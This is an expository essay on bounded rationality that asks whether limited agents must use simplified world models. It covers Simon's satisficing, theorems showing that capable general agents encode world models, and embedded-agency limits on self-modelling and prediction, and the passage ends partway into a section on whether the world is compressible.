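# Whether every bounded agent must use simple models of a complex world, and what this means for AI systems

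## The claim and the terms it uses

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents make decisions when they lack the information, time or computing power to work out the best thing to do. A recurring claim in the field is that such agents have to use simplified models of the world, because the world contains far more than any of them could store or calculate. The economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who have contributed to the field do not always mean the same thing by "simplified" or "have to". A related claim is that no increase in computing speed would let an agent do without simplified models or rules of thumb.

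A driver planning a route across a city is in this position on a small scale. Her map shows streets, junctions and perhaps one-way signs. It leaves out parked lorries, pedestrians and other drivers' intentions, any of which might determine how long the trip takes. A map that included them all would take longer to read than the trip should take. She also considers only two or three routes, although a grid of streets ten blocks by ten has 184,756 equally short routes between opposite corners. This second limit is her own, since a navigation program can find a provably shortest route on such a map in a fraction of a second without listing all the alternatives. It therefore takes a close look at each simplification to tell whether she makes it from necessity or from habit.

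### Simon's two ways to satisfice

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. He argued that the problems a person would have to solve to behave fully rationally in the real world are far larger than those a human mind can formulate and solve. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what a decision-maker would need to choose as classical economics prescribes. She would have to know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how she values those consequences now and later, and have one consistent scale for comparing them, however unlike they are.

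He had noticed the gap in 1934–5, while studying public playgrounds run jointly by Milwaukee's school board and public works department. The two heads agreed on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return on one against that on the other. They could not, because nobody had measured what either kind of spending produced. One official thought of a playground as a green space in the city, the other as a place where children play with adult help, and each judged the budget accordingly.

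In the lecture, Simon gave two options for someone who cannot meet the classical requirements. They can simplify the world until the best solution is computable and then compute it, or they can keep a more realistic picture and settle for a solution that is good enough. He added that "neither approach, in general, dominates the other". The driver might find the fastest route on a map with fixed travel times, or she might consider traffic, weather and parking and accept the first route that looks likely to get her there by nine. Simon called both approaches satisficing. The word more often means accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best, which describes only the driver's second method.

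His example of an optimum in a simplified world came from factory planning. A company with uncertain orders can keep production steady if it pays to hold stock. Finding the best production rule means working out how today's choice affects the best choices on all later days, and the computing burden is often intolerable. With his colleagues Holt, Modigliani and Muth, Simon assumed that all the costs were quadratic. The best rule then becomes linear and easy to compute, and of the whole probability distribution of future sales only the average matters. A single period is enough to see why. If the company makes x units, sales turn out to be S, and the cost is (x − S)², then the expected cost is

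(x − E[S])² + Var(S),

where E[S] is average sales and Var(S) is their variance. The variance does not depend on x, so the company should make E[S] units and can disregard everything else about the distribution.

That advice is perfect when costs are quadratic. But suppose that sales will be 80 or 120 with equal chances, so that the rule recommends making 100, and that in reality each unsold unit costs the company 1 dollar and each missing unit costs it 9. Making 100 then costs 100 dollars on average, while making 120 costs only 20. A better-chosen quadratic would shrink the difference, but Simon claimed only that such solutions are, at best, satisfactory for the real problem. He also noted the historical irony that Muth later built a theory of perfect rationality on the same special case.

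### Agents, models, abstractions and heuristics

A *bounded agent* is an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or program, whose memory, computing time and data are limited relative to the situation it must act in. For example, a cheap computer is bounded with respect to chess but not noughts and crosses, because it can store the outcome of every position in noughts and crosses.

A *world model* is anything in an agent, explicit or implicit, from which one can predict the consequences of actions. *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks 2018) traces part of the idea's history through neglected books. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, on which it can try out alternatives before acting. Such a model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor,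 a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tide does. He observed that such devices are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the processes they imitate. In 1965 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a definition that does not require resemblance at all. He wrote that an object A* is a model of A, for some observer, to the extent that the observer can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest him. By this definition, a model is accurate only relative to the questions someone wants to answer with it. The definition of a world model used here includes implicit models, which makes it easier for an agent to count as having one.

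An *abstraction* is a description that treats different situations as the same. If a city has n independent features, each either present or absent, and a map records k of them, the same map fits 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different cities. A map that leaves out twenty features fits more than a million. In a 1945 passage that Podnieks quotes, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough for anyone to grasp and control without abstraction. Podnieks separates abstraction from idealization, in which the modeller replaces a complicated structure with a simpler one. Leaving footpaths off a map only makes it incomplete, but drawing a winding lane as straight is an idealization and makes the map false in that detail. The factory's quadratic costs are also an idealization.

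A *heuristic* is a rule that guides or shortens a search or judgement but doesn't guarantee the best answer. "At each junction, take the road that points most nearly at the destination" is a heuristic for drivers. It works well until the driver has to cross a river with only one bridge, which may lie in another direction. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell used heuristics to explain how people solve problems after examining only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

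### Four senses of "simple"

People call models simple for different reasons. A *coarse* model distinguishes few states. A *short* model takes little space to write down. A *fast* model makes predictions quickly. A *sparse* model contains few quantities to estimate from data. Because these properties often occur together, it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

The laws of physics are short, but applying them can take an enormous amount of computation. In *The Theory of Everything*, Laughlin and Pines (2000) observed that two equations of quantum mechanics cover, for practical purposes, the whole of the everyday material world. Physicists have solved these equations accurately for isolated atoms and small molecules, and the results match experiment in minute detail. Beyond about ten particles, an accurate solution is out of reach. If the wavefunction of one particle (the mathematical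 object that encodes its possible states) takes N numbers to store, the wavefunction of k particles takes Nᵏ. If N is 1,000, ten particles require 10³⁰ numbers. Laughlin and Pines concluded that no computer will ever overcome this barrier. Their calculation applies to storing the complete wavefunction on a conventional machine, and chemists get useful answers about much larger molecules by approximating it. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac had already said that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, but that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted in *From digital hype to analogue reality*, 2020).

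The reverse case is a model that is long but quick to use, such as a table of travel times between every two of a city's 5,000 junctions. It has about 25 million entries but answers each question with a single look-up. A model can also be coarse without being short. A model of a drawbridge may have only two states, open and closed, while the rule for which of them holds at a given hour runs to pages of tides, holidays and shipping bookings. The forecast that today's journey will take as long as yesterday's is sparse, since it needs only one number from the past, but it is not coarse, because it distinguishes a journey of 31 minutes from one of 32.

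Simon made a similar point about scientific theories when he remarked that "succinctness of statement is not the only measure of a theory's simplicity". A theory in which firms maximize profit takes fewer words to state than one in which they satisfice, but it rests on much stronger assumptions about what human beings can know and compute. Someone who invokes Occam's razor therefore has to decide whether to prefer the shorter statement or the weaker assumptions.

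### Four senses of "necessary"

The word "must" in the claim also needs clarifying. Some simplification is logically necessary. An agent with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ distinct memory states. If the world has more states than that, at least two world states correspond to the same memory state, however the agent is designed.

Necessity by physics is weaker. Storing the complete wavefunction of 27 particles at N = 1,000 would take a memory that holds 10⁸¹ numbers. Such a memory involves no contradiction, but by the usual estimates the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to build it from.

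In practice, agents have to simplify long before they reach any such limit, because their computing power, money and time are limited. The planners Simon described had desk calculators and, a little later, early electronic computers, and they had to make their models simple enough for these machines, however severe the approximation. A simplification that is necessary in practice can stop being necessary, and Simon expected the recommendations of decision theory to change as computers became more powerful.

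Finally, simplification may be necessary for good performance, when an agent could be more exact but would do worse as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what she already knows, so the standard theory of probability requires her to be certain of it, and she can be certain only by computing it. If the computation costs more than the prize, she does better to treat the ten digits as equally likely. Savage suspected that amending the theory to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

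### The argument

Much of the evidence in Simon's lecture is about human beings: laboratory studies of problem solving, observations of how firms reach decisions. It bears on what people do. A claim about every bounded agent, including machines nobody has built yet, needs an argument that does not depend on human psychology. One can set it out in four premises:

1. A capable agent needs a world model.
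2. The world model of a bounded agent cannot be complete.
3. Even with a partial model, exact reasoning is often unaffordable.
4. Faster machines do not change this.

The conclusion is that every capable bounded agent works from a simplified model and relies on heuristics, no matter how fast it runs.

The premises support different points, and the conclusion is stronger than it looks. If a bounded agent's model is incomplete, it is coarse to some degree, in that it fails to distinguish some states of the world. But it need not be short, sparse or easy to compute with, and it might be enormous. The amount of computation that exact reasoning requires is a separate matter, because an agent can have a full set of rules without knowing what they imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes logical omniscience as knowledge of everything that follows from one's commitments. An agent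 without it has both of Simon's options. It can simplify the model until exact reasoning is feasible, or keep the richer model and reason by heuristics. So the difficulty of exact reasoning does not by itself force an agent to adopt a simpler model.

A faster processor doesn't provide more observations or storage. It does make reasoning faster, but how much that helps depends on how quickly the required resources grow with the size of the problem. In the example from quantum mechanics, a machine with a thousand times the memory has room for exactly one more particle. But for a factory with a handful of products, a thousandfold gain in speed might make an intolerably long calculation routine.

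People often add to this argument the claim that a simpler model sometimes predicts better, which none of the four premises supports. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of Google Flu Trends, a system that forecast flu-related visits to doctors. Its development drew on 50 million search terms and 450 million candidate algorithms. Gigerenzer's research group compared it with a rule that uses only the most recent data point and found the rule substantially more accurate. If such results hold generally, even an agent with unlimited computing time would have a reason to simplify when its data are limited. Gigerenzer and Goldstein confine the advantage to uncertain situations, where unexpected changes occur. They grant that simple heuristics cannot easily compete with machine learning in chess, where the rules are fixed and every possible move is known.

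## Whether an agent needs a model at all

The argument above assumes that a capable agent needs a world model, but some useful devices seem to work without one. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it warms up, and nothing in it predicts how warm the room will be in an hour. Roboticists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about how far this style of control could go. Since 2025, several researchers have proved theorems that establish fairly exactly which agents need a model and how good it has to be.

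### Brooks and the world as its own model

The best-known case against models comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). In much artificial intelligence research at the time, engineers wrote a symbolic description of a robot's surroundings, and a program used it to plan the robot's actions. Brooks objected that the hard part of intelligence was deciding what to put in the description and what to leave out, and that the engineers had done this before the program started. The description also went out of date as soon as the surroundings changed, for example when somebody moved a chair.

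Brooks's own robots had no central description of the world. He built them in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran all the time. Such a robot doesn't need to remember where the chairs are, because it senses a chair when it gets near one. Brooks concluded that the world is its own best model, because it is never out of date and leaves nothing out.

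This suits a bounded agent, since looking at the world again takes very little memory. A driver in slow traffic does much the same when she brakes because the car in front has braked. But she can only see the present. She can't see from five miles away whether a drawbridge will be down when she arrives, and by the time she reaches it and finds out, the other route may be too long.

Brooks's view later gained support from machine learning, where engineers train "model-free" agents by trial and error without building in a model of the environment. Some of these agents can handle a wide range of tasks, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) grants that this has largely supported his view. His argument is strongest against models that engineers design. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer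 and its Environment* that the argument leaves open whether a successful agent contains an implicit model, and researchers have found signs of such models inside trained networks.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published what looked like a proof of the opposite view. They called it *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their set-up, a regulator observes the state of a system and responds to it, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this by entropy,

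−Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible always gives the same response to the same state. If it sometimes gave different responses to the same state, with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome was already more common overall. The response is therefore a function of the state, and they called this function a model of the system.

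However, the function can be constant. Suppose the driver wants her journey time to be predictable. The road takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 50 in heavy traffic, while the train always takes 40. If she takes the train every day, the entropy of her journey time is zero and she is a perfect regulator. She responds the same way to every state of the traffic, so she needs to know nothing about it. A train that always took four hours would do just as well, because entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, not how good it is. Richens and colleagues do not accept such a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model.

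In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator has only partial evidence about the system and must store what it has learned before it finds out which of many possible tasks it faces. For example, the driver might hear a traffic report at breakfast, write herself a note, and only later learn where she has to go. If she always goes to the same office, a note saying "take the train" may be enough. But if she could be going anywhere in the city, and any change in the traffic probabilities would change the best route to at least one destination, her note has to preserve all of those probabilities. Otherwise she will sometimes choose a worse route than she could have chosen with the full report. She has to keep a model because she must be ready for many different tasks, and even doing a single task perfectly would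 not require one.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this kind for agents that act over many steps. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all these transition probabilities, with a limit on the error. This definition is narrower than the general sense of the term because it requires a number for every transition.

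A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. Goals may include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance, where d is its *failure rate*. If the best agent would succeed 60% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

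The method for finding a single transition probability P is to give the agent an either-or goal that amounts to a choice between two bets. Suppose the state is a certain junction, the action is to drive to the drawbridge, and P is the chance of finding the bridge raised. The agent first commits to a bet by either flashing its lights or sounding its horn. It then makes the trip N times, returning to the junction after each one. If it flashed its lights, it achieves the goal by finding the bridge raised at most k times, and if it sounded its horn, it has to find the bridge raised more than k times.

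Once it has made that choice, the agent can improve its chances only by completing the trips, so a perfect agent takes whichever bet is likelier to succeed. The experimenter repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At first the agent bets on "more than k", and it switches to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of raised bridges. With N = 10 and P = 0.3, the chance of at most two raised bridges is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so the agent switches at k = 3. An experimenter who doesn't know P can estimate it from the switching point, because a perfect agent switches at 3 only if P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. A longer series of trips narrows the range.

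The estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If d is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the same example, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and an experimenter who divides the switching point by N would estimate P at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

Each trip contributes two sub-goals (set off from the junction, then find the bridge raised or lowered) and the opening move is one more, so N trips make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

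|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Some values of this bound are:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate d | Bound for P = 0.5 | Bound for P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 10,001 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.0014 |
| 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.014 |

A perfect agent at depth 101 must therefore encode an even chance to within about 0.07. (The bound is loose here, because a perfect agent's switching point is always within one of the average, NP, so with 50 trips the error is at most 0.02.) For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.014, so an estimate of zero is within it, and the procedure returns zero. The chance that a one-in-a-hundred event never happens in 50 trips is about 61%, so a perfect agent accepts the bet on "at most 0" straight away, just as it would if the event were impossible. The same is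 true of any event rarer than about 1 in 73. To guarantee that the estimate of a 0.01 probability is within a tenth of the true value, the bound requires goals of depth about 20,000.

The last row of the table shows that greater goal depth can make up for a low success rate. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 has the same guaranteed accuracy as a perfect agent at depth 101. The proof uses only the either-or goals, so the guarantee holds even if the agent does very badly at everything else.

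Depth matters because an agent that must achieve every goal with its first action needs no model in Richens and colleagues' sense, even if it is perfect (Theorem 2). Someone with one chance to turn on a light needs to know only which of two levers is more likely to work, not whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then perfect, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't learn them from the agent's choices. Much of what Brooks's robots did looks like this, such as turning to avoid the thing in front of them.

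Richens and colleagues also tried their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth up to 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth up to 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031, though most of the improvement from greater depth had come by depth 50. The agents probably could not have known the probabilities much more accurately than this. The most experienced agents had an average of 100 observations for each combination of state and action, and an estimate of a one-in-five probability from 100 observations is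 typically off by 0.03 or 0.04.

All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered models from their behaviour, which is encouraging. But the experimenters had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

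### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, but his result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets achieves at least half the best possible success rate while knowing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, 50 trips and no failures, his bound is about 0.11 instead of 0.07, and at a failure rate of 0.4 it is about 0.18 instead of 0.09. An agent can therefore avoid some learning by acting at random, but it can't avoid all of it if it performs well enough.

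His result for hidden states is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required trips, and it can achieve the goal without noticing. Only its first move requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals are instead stated in terms of what the agent observes, and it observes the same thing everywhere, it can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the transitions. He adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

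Cifuentes also simplified the questions. The original bets on 50 trips combine about 10¹⁵ possible orders of raised and lowered bridges. His version compares two sequences, such as "raised on the first trip" and "lowered on the first four trips". If a perfect agent prefers to bet on one raised bridge over four lowered in a row, but on three lowered in a row over one raised, then P is greater than (1 − P)⁴ and less than (1 − P)³. P must therefore be between 0.28 and 0.32. An agent's choices can reveal what it encodes even if it understands only fairly simple goals.

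Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the demand on performance instead. Richens and colleagues limit the agent's failure rate on every goal they use, while Nayebi limits only the average. He treats each task as a bet on whether something will happen, and calculates how far wrong bets lower the agent's success rate relative to the best possible. If an event has an 80% chance and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, its success rate is 74% instead of 80%, a shortfall of 7.5%. If the event has a 51% chance, the agent can bet against it every time and fall short by only 4%. An agent with good average performance must therefore get the clear cases mostly right, but it may ignore the difference between 51% and 49%. Greater depth also no longer guarantees unlimited accuracy, because part of Nayebi's error bound depends on the average shortfall and stays the same however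 many trips the agent makes.

Nayebi also deals with hidden states by asking only about future observations. A model in his sense is whatever enables the agent to predict what it will observe if it takes a given series of actions. This is close to Minsky's definition, under which something is a model only relative to the questions it can be used to answer. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent puts the chance of an event above or below one half. To recover the number itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and he varies that chance. With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

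Nayebi's results require the tasks to include plenty of bets where one answer is clearly right and plenty where the other is. If nearly all the bets have the same right answer, an agent can do well by always giving it, like the constant driver on her train. More generally, he observes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, found the same for agents that have to work out from experience which of several environments they are in. If two environments call for different actions at the same point, and the wrong action is bad enough, a nearly perfect agent must remember enough to tell them apart there. It can merge them in memory if the same actions are good enough in both.

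### An agent with only one purpose

All of these agents have to handle many goals. Harwood and colleagues asked how much information about the world a policy must contain if it serves only one goal. Their agent maximizes the sum or average over time of a reward that depends on the state. Its policy is a table that lists one action for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible tables, or about 10¹⁴.

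To somebody who knows nothing about the environment, every table is equally likely to be the best one. The reason is a symmetry. Take any environment in which one table is best, and swap the effects of the actions on which it differs from a second table. The result is an equally likely environment in which the second table is best. Learning which table is actually best therefore gives

log₂(5²⁰) = 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

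of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

Since a table of this size can hold at most 46 bits, all of its content is information about the environment. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and 46 bits would be enough to write down only about seven of them to two decimal places. The table records which action is best in each state. This rules out a great many environments, but it doesn't determine any particular transition probability. It would therefore be generous to call the table a model, since one can't use it to predict the consequences of an action.

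### Encoding a model and using one

The premise that a capable agent needs a world model is therefore true of some agents and not others. It fails for the thermostat, and for perfect agents whose goals all lie one step ahead. Under the theorems' assumptions, it holds for an agent that can pursue many different multi-step goals and choose well from the first move. Looking at the world, as Brooks recommended, is not enough to meet that last requirement. An agent that could make twenty trips to the bridge before it had to bet could start in complete ignorance and count, but by remembering the count it would begin to build a model. Richens and colleagues accept that some learning of this kind is unavoidable in environments that are too difficult to model in advance, and that its speed depends on how fast the agent can interact with the world.

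Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, so that an outsider who asks the agent enough questions can work them out. They don't show that the agent consults these probabilities when it acts, and Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim that it plans. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table, compiled by someone else, that lists the right move for every goal and every history, and it would then act without doing anything that resembles prediction.

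A bounded agent is unlikely to be such a table, though. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and each set of combinations defines a different goal of the form "eventually reach one of these". There are therefore 2¹⁰⁰ goals, or about 10³⁰, even at a depth of one. A table with an entry for each would be far too large to store, while a full set of transition probabilities takes only 1,900 numbers. An agent with limited memory thus has a reason to work out its moves from something compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This makes it plausible that a bounded agent uses a model, but it isn't part of any of the proofs, and there might be compact rules that produce good moves without making predictions.

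A full set of transition probabilities also leaves out some causal information. If a warning light and a barrier at the bridge always change together, the probabilities are the same whether the light controls the barrier or the barrier controls the light. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can handle new goals without knowing which controls which, but needs causal knowledge of this kind to cope with changes to the environment itself, such as somebody disconnecting the light. Nayebi adds that the probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

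These results fit poorly with the larger claim that bounded agents must use *simple* models, because none of them gives an agent a reason to simplify. As goals get deeper and failures rarer, the model has to become more accurate, and events that an agent could once treat as impossible need a probability. The theorems do allow an agent to neglect events too rare to affect its goals and distinctions that its tasks never test. The amount it can neglect ranges from a great deal, for a narrow or short-sighted agent, to very little, for one that has to be ready for anything.

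The theorems also imply that if an agent can't accurately model some part of the world, because that part is too large, too changeable or too poorly observed, then no training or clever design will make it reliably good at long and varied tasks there. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and they expect agents with guaranteed performance to be effectively confined to domains they can feasibly learn to model. They think the limits are probably tighter in realistic environments than in the small, fully observable ones their proof covers.

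## Why an agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it

The agents in those theorems could learn everything about their environment because it had a limited number of states and they could keep their model outside it. A person or a robot has to keep its model in a brain or computer that is part of the world. This limits how complete the model can be, however fast the agent thinks.

### Counting states

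An agent with k bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ memory states, so it can't record every state of a world that takes more than k bits to describe. A computer with 10 bits, for example, can't keep track of 30 traffic lights that are each red or green, whatever program it runs.

A computer that tracked only five lights would have memory to spare, but it still couldn't hold a complete model of the system made up of the lights and itself. If a cable breaks, its memory may contain "green" for a light that has turned red. The memory is then in the same state as it would be if the light were green, so the computer can't tell the two situations apart. Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether or not it involves chance.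 In the classical case, the reason is that the observer has fewer independently variable parts than the whole system, as *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) points out.

Under Breuer's result, the computer can still check the cable, but it can't check everything at once, including whatever it uses to do the checking.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The best-known theoretical agent without such limits is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it as a foil for real agents. AIXI receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. It doesn't know what the environment is, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long the weight

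2^(−ℓ(q)),

and discards any program that disagrees with its observations so far. It then takes the action that leads to the most reward on average over the remaining programs, assuming that it goes on choosing in the same way. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the observations, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that produced the right observations. But it could never calculate how much weight was still to come, so it couldn't confirm that it had the right average.

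AIXI predicts nearly as well in the long run as any computer program. Suppose a forecaster's loss on each prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over any length of time, AIXI's total loss exceeds that of a 1,000-bit program by at most about 1,000 bits. Demski and Garrabrant note that this holds even if no program reproduces the world exactly. The known guarantees about AIXI's actions are weaker, because they assume that the environment behaves like one of the programs AIXI considers. An environment that contained AIXI would not be among them, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't.

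### Embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her predictions have to include her own decisions.

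Alexei can learn by starting with all the possible games and ruling out those that don't match what he sees, until only the true one and its equivalents are left. Emmy can't store even one detailed and accurate hypothesis about her whole world, so the truth isn't among the possibilities she starts with. Statisticians use the term *realizability* for the assumption that the truth is among the starting possibilities. Without that assumption, ordinary learning can go wrong in surprising ways.

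For example, suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the agent is 98% sure of the first hypothesis, and when tails are ten ahead, it is 98% sure of the second. With a fair coin both will happen again and again, so the agent will keep swinging between two confident, false beliefs however much data it gets. This agent could easily add the missing hypothesis, but an embedded agent can't add a complete hypothesis about the whole world.

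### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

Emmy also has to model herself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include every detail of the agent, so it would be as big as the agent and could not fit inside the agent's head.

This is not quite right if it means that nothing can contain a full description of itself. Consider this instruction:

*Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

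An instruction that contains a quotation can make anyone who follows it write out the whole instruction, including the quotation, because the same words serve once as an order and once as the material to copy. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own complete text, and a program can also analyse that text instead of printing it. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique when they describe an agent that reasons about its own source code.

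A program's text stays the same while it runs, but the contents of its memory change. If all k bits of an agent's memory can vary freely, a separate record of them takes k bits and leaves no room for anything else. The agent could use half of its memory to store a copy of the other half, which would give it a full record of itself but only half as much memory to think with.

Simulation also takes time. Suppose an agent needs two steps of work to simulate one step of its own past, starting from when it was switched on. After 1,000 steps, it has simulated its first 500, at which point the simulated agent has simulated its own first 250, and so on. Such a simulation is possible, but it falls further behind the longer it runs. Simulating other agents can be worse, because if two agents each try to predict the other by running the other's program, neither ever finishes.

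An agent therefore cannot hold a complete, running and up-to-date simulation of itself and its surroundings. A much simpler model is often enough. A driver can predict that she will leave for work at eight without simulating her own brain, because she has decided to and usually keeps to her decisions.

### Questions a predictor cannot answer

Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that even an agent with unlimited memory and speed would get some questions wrong. He was replying to the French mathematician Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could foresee the whole future because it knew every force and position in nature. Wolpert describes any device that predicts, observes or remembers by how someone sets it up, including the question they ask it, and by the yes-or-no answer it ends with. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some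 set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Is this the value?" To infer whether the sky will be cloudy at noon, it must be able to always answer correctly both "Will it be cloudy?" and "Will it be clear?"

Every device has some quantity it can't infer. The simplest example is its own answer. If a device is asked "Will you answer no?" and answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did. One could also ask a version of this question about physics, namely whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of states it could be in if the device answers yes at eleven. In a clockwork universe this is a question about the positions of particles at noon, and the device still can't answer it correctly. It would fail even if somebody had written the right answer into its program.

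Adding a second device to answer the questions the first can't answer doesn't solve the problem, because the two together form a device that also has a question it can't answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a version with two people, each of whom can be asked any question regardless of what the other is asked. Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so at least one of them is wrong.

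These results limit what a device can be guaranteed to infer, and they concern unusual questions. A bystander could correctly report what the device will answer, and for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. Wolpert grants that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people want answers to particular questions, not every possible one. So his theorems are no reason for an agent to leave traffic or weather out of its model. Lack of memory is a much more serious limit, because it affects ordinary questions too.

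A problem like Wolpert's arises when the world reacts to predictions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and build a different route, so no map can be accurate. But the reaction is usually milder. Suppose a radio station's forecast of an x-minute delay on a bridge keeps enough drivers away that the actual delay is 30 − x/2 minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes then comes true. Wolpert criticizes earlier writers for claiming that a prediction can never allow for its own effects, since control engineers routinely deal with such effects.

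### What if the world is compressible?

One objection to the counting argument is that the world may be much simpler than it looks. A photograph of a chessboard takes up millions of bits, but "an empty chessboard, seen from above" describes most of it. If the laws of physics are short, perhaps a complete model of the world could be short too.

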